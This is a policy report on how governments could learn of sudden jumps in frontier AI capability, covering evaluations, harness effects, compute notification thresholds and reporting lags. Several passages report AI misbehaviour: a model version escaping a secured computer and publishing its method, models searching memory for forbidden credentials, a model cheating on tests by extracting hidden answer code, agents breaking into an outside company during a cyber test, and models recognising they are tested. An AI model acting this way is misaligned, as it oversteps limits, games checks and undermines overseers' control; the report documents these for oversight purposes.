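# How governments would learn of a sudden jump in frontier AI capability

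## What governments need to know, and the routes by which they can learn it

Frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the time, usually find out what a new model can do before anyone else. Governments learn later, from the company, their own tests, an employee who discloses it, intelligence agencies, or harm the model has already caused. The delay matters most when the capability affects security, because defenders need time to fix weaknesses that an attacker with a similar model could exploit.

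Suppose that engineers at such a company have been working with a new model for two weeks when one of them asks it to check a piece of network software for faults. The model returns a working method of breaking into a product that hospitals and ministries use. The company's previous model could not do this. Perhaps a dozen people now know, and none of them works for a government. An official who heard of it that afternoon would also need to know whether the model succeeds every time or one time in fifty, what an attempt costs, how much expert help it needs, who else can already use the model, and how soon a rival's model will match it. The official would need those answers to decide whether to call the software's maker, warn every hospital or wait.

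### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is a rise in what the best AI systems can do that is much larger or faster than officials expected from the recent trend. Because the definition depends partly on what officials expected, even a steady advance counts as a jump if their forecast was poor.

Officials seldom write such forecasts down. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, did so for Zero Energy, a test that simulates a company network. It spent five months building the network, which has no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the US developer OpenAI, had failed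 every attempt. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The models ran without their safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. These conditions limit what the result shows about the danger to a real company, but they do less to explain why the older model failed on the same range. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes UK AISI calling its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and better tools or a larger budget could improve the models' performance.

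A common measure of the trend itself is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the time at which the curve crosses the chosen rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. This does not mean that it can work alone for two hours. Because the measure pools many tasks, a model's ability in one narrow field, such as code-breaking, can improve suddenly while the horizon stays on trend.

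At Zero Energy, the jump came with a new model. Rules can catch this kind of jump most easily, because a new model has a name, a training run and a launch date.

An old model can also improve. Post-training, which follows the first large training run and includes reinforcement learning, can add capability at a small share of the original cost, and so can better tools. Models also do better when they compute for longer on a problem. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats this as a way to raise capability separate from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A government that tested a model in March may therefore have an outdated result by June, even though the model's name is the same.

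Governments may also need to learn of a discovery someone has made with a model. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported, for example, that AI companies privately alerted the US government to weaknesses in present-day encryption. Officials may know the model well but not the discovery, which is a fact about mathematics or software. Anyone who learns that fact may be able to use it without the model.

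### The life of a frontier model

A frontier model passes through roughly six stages. The stages overlap in practice because developers continue post-training after release, but they show how early a government can first learn about a model through each route.

| Stage | What the developer does | Routes that can first open here |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Buys or rents chips and sets the size of the training run | Records of chips and data centres; advance notice of a run; intelligence on foreign developers |
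| Training | Carries out the first large computation | Notice that a run has passed a compute threshold; consultation on a model under development |
| Post-training | Adds skills and safeguards, and tests interim versions | The developer's own early test results, if it shares them |
| Internal deployment | Lets staff use the model inside the company | Government testing before release; private briefings; whistleblowers; reports of incidents inside the company |
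| Limited release | Gives selected partners access | Officials' own use of the model; warnings from partners |
| Public release | Opens the model to customers or publishes it | Public documentation; independent tests; reports of harm to outsiders |

The engineer found the way into the hospital software during internal deployment, which can last as long as the developer likes. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that, under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The 30 days count back from that release, so if a company uses a model internally for four months beforehand and grants the full window, it will have had the model to itself for three months.

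The order could also help the government learn about models earlier. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that developers may consult the government on whether a model still under development qualifies. Both steps are voluntary. Defense One reported that the White House has told developers the testing programme excludes open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download and modify.

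Several public bodies receive information about frontier models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Its page at NIST, the standards institute that houses it, now gives its name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security, decides which models the June order covers. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, the events that US state laws require developers to report. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models and receives reports of serious incidents, the harms that the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to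 report. Systemic-risk models are those under the Act's strictest duties, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is one of them.

### Signals about inputs, abilities and harm

These bodies may receive information about the resources that go into a model, what it can do, or the harm that has followed. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says developers could report all three: details of current and upcoming training runs, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and accounts of concrete harms and near misses.

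Input signals come first and are the easiest to count. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A large training run also needs a great many chips for a long time. Smuggled chips, however, leave no formal records. Compute is also a poor guide to ability, because developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 3 × 10^25 in a year at the low estimate, and less than 2 × 10^24 at the high one. An official who monitors compute can tell that a large training run is under way, but can't tell much about what the resulting model will be able to do. A discovery made with an existing model may not show up in the inputs at all.

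Capability evaluations provide signals about abilities by testing what a model can do, rather than what it does in ordinary use. They are the most direct way to answer the official's question, but they are limited by the test itself and by elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training testers use to try to bring out a model's full ability. UK AISI's earlier cyber tests contained planted attack paths, so they could not show whether a model would find a way into a network without one. The institute needed five months to build a new test for that.

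Harm signals come latest because someone must first use the ability outside a test, the victim must notice, an investigator must trace the damage to an AI system, and somebody must report it. A spy who uses the ability to break in undetected produces no such signal. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports when Kolt and colleagues wrote, covers only tangible harms from deployed systems, so an ability that exists only inside a company cannot appear there.

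Reports of near misses can alert governments to a capability jump sooner. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency asked organisations that train or evaluate AI agents in October 2026 to voluntarily report "control incidents" and near misses. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. An agent breaking out of its test environment during training would qualify, and officials could receive the report before any customer had the model.

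But the word "uninstructed" excludes the hospital case. The engineer asked for faults and the model found them, so there was no control incident. The case fits better under information sharing, which NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats as a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority about a qualifying event. A dangerous ability that works as its user intended may not produce a qualifying event until someone misuses it.

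### The four stages of the warning lag

The warning lag is the time from when a capability exists to when an official able to act on it understands that it exists. For news that comes from the developer, it is a sum:

warning lag = time to recognise + time to decide + time to transmit + time to understand

In a hypothetical case, a developer takes 40 days to recognise an ability, ten to decide to tell the government and one to send the message, and officials take nine more to understand it. A rule that halved the sending time would shorten this 60-day lag by only half a day.

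Recognition can be slow because a model may have an ability for weeks before anyone asks it a question that reveals it. A legal deadline that starts when the developer learns of the ability does not shorten this stage, and may give the developer a reason not to look for one.

Developers may have reasons other than a wish for secrecy to withhold news of a capability jump. Disclosing a flaw widely can help attackers before defenders have a fix. In July 2026, according to CyberScoop, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had no settled answer on what AI companies, outside researchers and officials should do if a model broke the cryptography that critical infrastructure depends on. Developers may also fear how officials will respond to the news. In June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, and Anthropic disabled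 the models for all customers to comply.

Transmission takes minutes if the sender knows whom to call and both ends have a secure line. It takes longer if the message goes to the wrong office. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be the best recipients in their own fields. Experts would then read the message, but either the developer would have to choose the right agency or a central office would have to forward it.

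Some routes skip stages. A whistleblower can inform the government without the company deciding to do so. Government testers with direct access to the model can recognise an ability themselves, even one that the developer has missed. Whatever the route, officials must still understand what they learn, which takes money and staff. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

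The June dispute with Anthropic was partly about this stage. Officials accused the company of having known that a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, could occur. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* argues that specialists consider every current model vulnerable to jailbreaks and judge a particular breach by its severity. Nobody had publicly confirmed that the alleged breach existed. Government sources complained that the two sides seemed to speak different languages.

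Even first-hand experience of a model can reach decision-makers in distorted form. The same month, citing the head of the NSA, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. But an official said in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a joint exercise with intelligence agencies, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The difference matters for the response, because vulnerabilities call for repairs, while a break-in within hours might justify taking systems offline.

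## What developers know about their own models

A developer can report only what it has found. In the hospital example, the company had nothing to report until an engineer asked the question that exposed the model's ability. The same limit applies to sources that seem independent of the company. A whistleblower knows only what someone at the company has noticed, and a spy who copies its files gets test results its managers already have. Outside testers can find something new, but they may rely on the developer to explain how to run the model. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it used a setup guide from OpenAI.

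### Predicting abilities from scale

Developers can forecast one property of a large model well before they train it. Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in its data, and it falls smoothly as training compute rises. The usual formula, known as a scaling law, is

loss = L₀ + A / C^b

where C is training compute, L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are constants that researchers estimate from small models. A company trains a series of cheap models, fits the curve and reads off the loss to expect from a much larger run.

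That number is of little use to an official, because the formula does not predict which tasks a model will manage at a given loss, and ability at a task can rise abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a break-in takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes the break-in about once in 200 attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds about 8% of the time, and at 99% about 60%. Part of the abruptness comes from scoring the task as all or nothing, although only a completed break-in harms the hospital. Someone who had measured the single steps could have seen the jump coming, but they would have needed to know which steps to measure.

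Real results show a similar contrast. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports two tests of the model's cyber skill. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.67. The other tested whether the models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had done this only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably, though the test environment left out some of the browser's defences. An official who saw only the CyberGym scores would have expected a somewhat better assistant for finding bugs.

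Mythos Preview's cyber skills came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from explicit training, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. A list of Anthropic's training goals would therefore not have helped much in predicting them.

Particular abilities can also decline temporarily from one model to the next. Anthropic lists scores for three successive models on six automated research tasks. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 on three of them, including one that involves building a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run. Mythos Preview then beat both models on all six, although extrapolating from the first two compiler scores would have predicted a further decline.

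### One model, two scores

A model may fail a test only because of poor elicitation, so a capability evaluation sets a lower bound on what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 show how far below the model's full ability that bound can lie. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same model's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a task to the model, carries out its actions and manages what it can remember.

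The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can reuse its previous work. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model computes before it acts.

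| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, were the same in every run. With the Standard harness, a tester would have reported 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the Provider Adapter harness, the effort setting hardly changed the score. Spending does not explain the difference between the harnesses either, since the best Standard run cost about $26,000 and the best Provider Adapter run about $19,000.

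To measure a jump between two models, an official needs scores from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's came from a different one. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still about 55 points higher than Sol. The higher score is the better guide to what a capable user could do with the model, though, because such a user would choose the better harness.

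OpenAI itself was slow to see how much test settings affected its model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, so its low score on puzzle games left the company "puzzled", according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers read the model's attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed the same kind of effect. OpenAI adds that low public scores had surprised it before, for the same reason.

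In that case, OpenAI already used the missing settings in its products. Sometimes the better tools do not yet exist when the company runs its tests. One of Anthropic's research tasks requires the model to make low-level code run faster. With the standard harness, the software around the model, Opus 4.6 sped the code up 190 times, just short of the 200 times that Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work. With an experimental harness it reached 427 times, well past the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview, the newer model, reached 399 times with the standard harness. The better harness therefore improved the old model's result by more than switching to the new model did, without a new training run that anyone could report.

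Ordinary mistakes and shortages also limit what developers know about their own models. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a fault that had restricted some models to 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of working text when they could handle a million. It reran the affected tests on Opus 4.6 and concluded that its earlier decisions still stood. Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview's cyber results were still improving when it reached the testers' token limit. Tests that need human volunteers or experts took so long that Anthropic ran them on an earlier version of the model and used automated tests to check that the later version had similar abilities.

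Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic found internal signs of such recognition in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview.

### Where the tests run out

A test can also become too easy to show a jump. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in all ten attempts at each. A more capable model could not score higher. Anthropic had also used a set of automated research tasks to rule out a dangerous level of ability, because a model that failed them was clearly below that level. Recent models pass nearly all of the tasks' thresholds, so the company no longer treats the results as evidence that a model is below that level.

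Time horizons were meant to avoid this ceiling, because researchers can keep adding longer tasks. But building and timing long tasks takes a lot of skilled labour, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its current task set. Its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran into that limit, and the model also cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

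METR's usual method counts an attempt that involves cheating as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. When METR left those attempts out, it had no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the estimate became 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. A time horizon of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, would look like an enormous jump.

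Which of those figures is more useful depends partly on what an official wants to know. Finding hidden code is a skill that an attacker would value, but it does not show that the model could have done the assigned task, so counting it as success would overstate the model's usefulness as an engineer. A ministry that received a single time horizon without the rule for scoring cheating would not know whether the figure counted such cases as successes.

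When tests can no longer distinguish one model's abilities from another's, developers rely more on opinion. Anthropic asked 18 employees about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic decided that the model could not automate AI research mainly because of the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides how a model's abilities affect the company's risk assessment. The officer had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic calls the judgement informed but accepts that its basis is hard to show to others.

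The same weakness remained when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In *Claude Opus 5*, the newsletter writer thezvi objected that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was relying on "vibes". A government can repeat a test on its own computers, but to check an officer's impression it would have to interview the same staff, many of whom might by then be using a newer model.

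### Who inside the company knows

The people who know about a new ability may also have no reason to contact a government. A research team training a model sees the model's scores rise week by week. The safety staff may get a version only when it is ready for their tests, and the policy staff, who usually know which official to call, may hear the results even later.

At Anthropic, information about a model's capabilities passes through several people. Specialists write up what the model can do, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Before Mythos Preview went into wide internal use, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours from the tools that let it act on company systems. A small group had access while a team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Research leaders then reviewed one combined recommendation.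 This brought technical groups together quickly, but a government official would still have depended on one of those people to recognise that a finding mattered outside the company and pass it on.

Even staff who know the model well may disagree about it, as the survey of 18 people suggests. They may also overestimate it at first. In the first weeks of internal use, several people claimed that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic followed up each claim, it found that the contribution was real but smaller than first described, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a method that a person had specified. A company that alerted the government after every such claim would raise false alarms, so some delay for checking is reasonable, though a reluctant company could use checking as an excuse to wait.

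Developers deliberately limit who has some of the information about their models. Anthropic attributes the jump to specific advances by human researchers, and interviewed the people involved to confirm that earlier AI models had given little help. It shared further details with outside reviewers but not with the public, because the research was commercially sensitive. Those details could help an official judge how soon a rival might make the same advance.

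Outsiders can get a company to bring its scattered knowledge together. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR designed the exercise to examine a whole company at regular intervals, without waiting for a product launch. But any company could withdraw without the public knowing, and each could remove its own confidential information from the report. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

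*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers also disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are. An official could use this information to estimate how many people have had a chance to notice alarming behavior. If only thirty researchers have used a model, a report that none of them has seen any is weak reassurance.

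### Surprises after testing

The Mythos Preview system card gives the clearest recent account of a developer surprised by its own model. Anthropic had seen during training that the model would be very capable, so it introduced a 24-hour review. The review found no sign that the model was pursuing consistent goals of its own against the company's wishes, and recommended going ahead. Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Some versions inspected the memory of running programs and found login credentials, including ones the company had deliberately kept out of reach.

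In another case, an early version was instructed during a test to escape from a secured computer and message the researcher. It broke out and gained broad internet access, and the researcher learned of this from an unexpected email while in a park. Without being asked, the model had also posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

Anthropic writes that it was "not aware of the level of risk" from these versions when it first deployed them internally. The trouble occurred during long working sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests had imitated poorly. Late in the process, Anthropic also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities, and it says it is not confident that it has found them all. These admissions are credible because they go against the company's interest, but they do not show how often other developers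 miss something similar and do not disclose it.

The incidents involved conduct as well as ability. A model may be able to search memory for passwords long before it does so unprompted, and a test of ability alone would not show when it starts doing so. Developers often start testing for such conduct only after it has caused trouble. OpenAI built a new evaluation after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents broke into an outside company's systems during a cyber test. The evaluation gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is encouraging about the risk of a repeat, but the next surprise may be something nobody has yet written a test for.

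Developers can be wrong about their own defences too. Charnock and colleagues cite a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. A developer cannot report an incident to the government if its monitoring system misses it.

### Trend lines and continuous testing

Even so, developers usually have some idea of how capable their new models will be, because most models fall close to the trend. METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged it an on-trend improvement. Companies also test versions of a model throughout training, so they can see a rise before anyone uses the finished product. Even Mythos Preview was less of a break from the trend than it may seem, since the UK's AISI called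 it a step up at a time when cyber performance was already improving rapidly.

Anthropic's own figures make it possible to test how much a trend line would have helped. The company combines results from hundreds of benchmarks into one score per model, using a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI. The statistical method, which resembles the one examination boards use, puts test difficulty and model ability on a single scale, so models can be compared without taking all the same tests.

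Anthropic then fitted one straight line to its models' best scores from an earlier period and another to those from a later period. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on which of three dates Anthropic used to divide the periods. Someone who had extended the earlier line would have expected a much weaker model than Mythos Preview.

The estimate is rough because it depends on a small number of models and on which benchmarks Anthropic included, few of which were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic also did not know whether the faster pace would last. Opus 5 later scored 162.1 on the index, which thezvi places on the steeper line that began with Mythos Preview. A forecaster who had switched to the steeper line in April would have been about right in July, but the old line would have underestimated both models. Extrapolation works well between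 breaks in the trend but does not predict the breaks themselves, which governments most need to hear about.

Evaluators can also fall back on trend lines when a measurement fails. When its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave no usable horizon, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. That was a reasonable judgement, and the other scores gave it some independent support, but the trend itself could not show whether the model had departed from it.

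Continuous testing by the developer did better in the Mythos Preview case. The company recognised a large general gain before the model went into wide internal use, which began at least six weeks before the public announcement (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*). Slow recognition of the general gain was therefore not the main obstacle to early warning. The company could have told a government that a much stronger model was coming, even though it could not yet have listed everything the model would do.

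Catching gains that come without a new model requires repeated tests. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report benchmark scores at each major update of an internal model, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. If engineers finished a better harness the day after one report, officials might wait 89 days for a score that reflected it. The proposal also depends on benchmarks on which the best models may already score near the maximum. Charnock and colleagues also suggest a measure that needs no benchmark, which is the share of a company's internal inference that goes to the models doing its most sensitive work. Internal inference is the computing a company spends on running models for its own purposes. A sharp rise in that share would not identify a new ability, but it would give officials a reason to ask what staff were running and why.

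## Notice of training runs as an advance signal

Officials can also ask about a model before it exists, because the developer knows in advance roughly when a large training run will start and how much compute it will use. A notification rule requires developers to tell a public body about any run that exceeds a set amount of training compute. The 2023 US rule set this threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The EU AI Act sets it at 10^25 FLOP and gives developers two weeks to notify.

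### Counting the operations

The developer does the counting. For most language models it needs only one formula:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights that the model uses on each token) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, which makes 2 FLOP, and about 4 more to work out how to adjust that parameter, for a total of 6. The formula leaves out some smaller operations, but they matter only for a run very close to the compute threshold.

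Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the count is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

A training run of this size is nearly four times the European threshold, so its developer would have to notify the EU AI Office. The US rule would not have applied, because the run is well under half the American threshold.

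DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Counting all 671 billion parameters by mistake would give about 6 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, so a rule has to say which parameters count. Neither threshold would have given warning of V3, the base for the DeepSeek-R1 model that caused surprise in January 2025.

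### What the notice says

A notice of a training run could contain only the company's name and a number, but Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, suggests including much more. The notice would give the expected start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the training data, and the location and owner of the computing cluster. The company would also forecast the model's capability, say whether it might approach a risk threshold, and list the teams that will test it and the weeks they will have. Companies already have nearly all of this information because they plan such expensive runs in advance.

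Officials can check some of these entries against each other. Suppose a company reports a run of 10^26 FLOP that will last 30 days on 20,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip that can do about 10^15 operations a second. Even with every chip working at full speed, the cluster could reach only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so one of the figures must be wrong. Belfield proposes the same kind of comparison between compute, data, duration and expected capability, which scaling laws loosely relate. If a company forecast modest ability from an enormous run, officials would at least have reason to question it.

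The description of the data could help officials anticipate a particular skill. If a company plans to train on large amounts of biological sequence data, biosecurity experts can prepare tests months ahead. Such a description would have given less warning of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills, which Anthropic did not explicitly train.

Companies may object that reporting a training run's dates and compute would reveal their costs and launch plans to rivals. Belfield would let them report the sensitive details only to their home government. He also doubts that the largest runs can stay secret, since a cluster drawing a gigawatt of power makes economic sense only for frontier training and its power plant is visible in satellite images.

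### A month of training

A duty to notify can begin when a company plans a run, when the run crosses the line, or on a fixed reporting date. Training can be short enough for this choice to decide whether the notice comes early at all. In practice a large run gets perhaps 40% of its chips' top speed, a share that engineers call utilisation. For 100,000 H100s, that gives

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

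10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

If the company starts on 2 January, it finishes around the end of the month. A quarterly report on training runs from January to March would reach the government in April, two months after training ended. The engineer in the hospital example had been using the new model for only two weeks when the model broke into the software.

Officials would learn of a run sooner if the deadline for notice were counted from the day the run crosses the compute threshold, particularly if the threshold is low. The same cluster passes 10^25 FLOP on the third day. If the company then had two weeks to notify officials, they would hear on about day 17, with 12 days of training left. The European notice period can start even earlier, once the developer knows that the run will cross the threshold.

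Bigger runs take longer on the same hardware, and 10^27 FLOP would keep this cluster busy for nearly ten months. But companies also build bigger clusters, so governments can't rely on runs of that size continuing to take that long. Requiring companies to give notice of planned runs avoids this problem, though officials would receive some notices about runs that the company later postpones, shrinks or abandons.

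### Why governments chose compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), commissioned by California's governor, compares possible triggers by how early and how easily they can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify them. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it can't get test results until there is a model to test, and the number of people who depend on the model becomes known even later. Engineers also broadly agree on how to count compute, but not on how to measure dangerous capability.

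The burden also falls on few companies. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Belfield expected that only five to ten of the biggest companies would remain able to carry out frontier training runs, each completing one or two a year. At that rate, a small office could read every notice and call every sender. He concedes that a trigger based on capability would be more direct, but notes that people often learn what a system can do only after it has been trained or even released.

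Belfield notes that before such rules, a government could first learn of a powerful model from the company's announcement. Even a crude notice improves on that, because agencies can prepare without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do. CAISI could reserve staff and computers for the month when a model is due, and a cyber agency could help protect the weights from theft during training.

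### Capability that the count leaves out

All of this assumes that adding compute remains the main way to make models more capable. Belfield says so, and adds that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or companies could spread training over many sites.

Post-training weakens the assumption. A developer could train a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, add 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning and stay under the US threshold, even if the reinforcement learning produced most of the jump in capability. Another such round six months later would push the total over the threshold, but this would trigger notice only if the rule counts all the compute used to train the model rather than just the first large run.

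Notice of training runs does not cover computing done after training. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7 × 10^10 FLOP per token. An engineer who lets it write a million tokens on a hard problem, instead of a thousand, uses a thousand times as much compute on the answer without changing the training compute count.

Distillation, in which a company trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher", complicates the counting of training compute. Suppose a student with 70 billion parameters is trained on a trillion tokens written by a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Training the student takes about 4 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the text takes about twice that, which together is an eighth of the European threshold. But the student's ability partly depends on the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train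 the teacher, perhaps at another company. A regulator that counted all of this compute toward every student would receive notices from a great many harmless projects.

As algorithms improve, a given capability takes less compute, so later models can reach it without crossing a fixed threshold. At the rates that Barnett cites, a 3- to 60-fold improvement a year, a capability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would fall below the American threshold in about seven months to a little over two years. Lowering the threshold could compensate, but the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models.

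An official who ranks models by the FLOP in their notices could prepare for the wrong one, because a more capable model sometimes uses less training compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller system. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with the next generation, so this may have been temporary.

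These objections weaken the case for using compute to measure ability much more than the case for using it to decide when to ask questions. Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise against using training compute alone and would keep it, if at all, as an easy first filter for deciding whom to examine more closely. That seems right for frontier companies, which are likely to cross the compute threshold with some model every year, but it offers little protection against a capable model trained below the threshold, such as DeepSeek-V3.

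### Triggers that follow the company

If officials can learn so little about later improvements from a model's name and its training run, the duty to give notice could apply to the developer as a whole. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that today's systems get their abilities from a combination of base models, compute and scaffolding, meaning the tools and software around a model. Once a company is covered, officials can ask about new scaffolding or a round of post-training without first deciding whether it counts as a new model.

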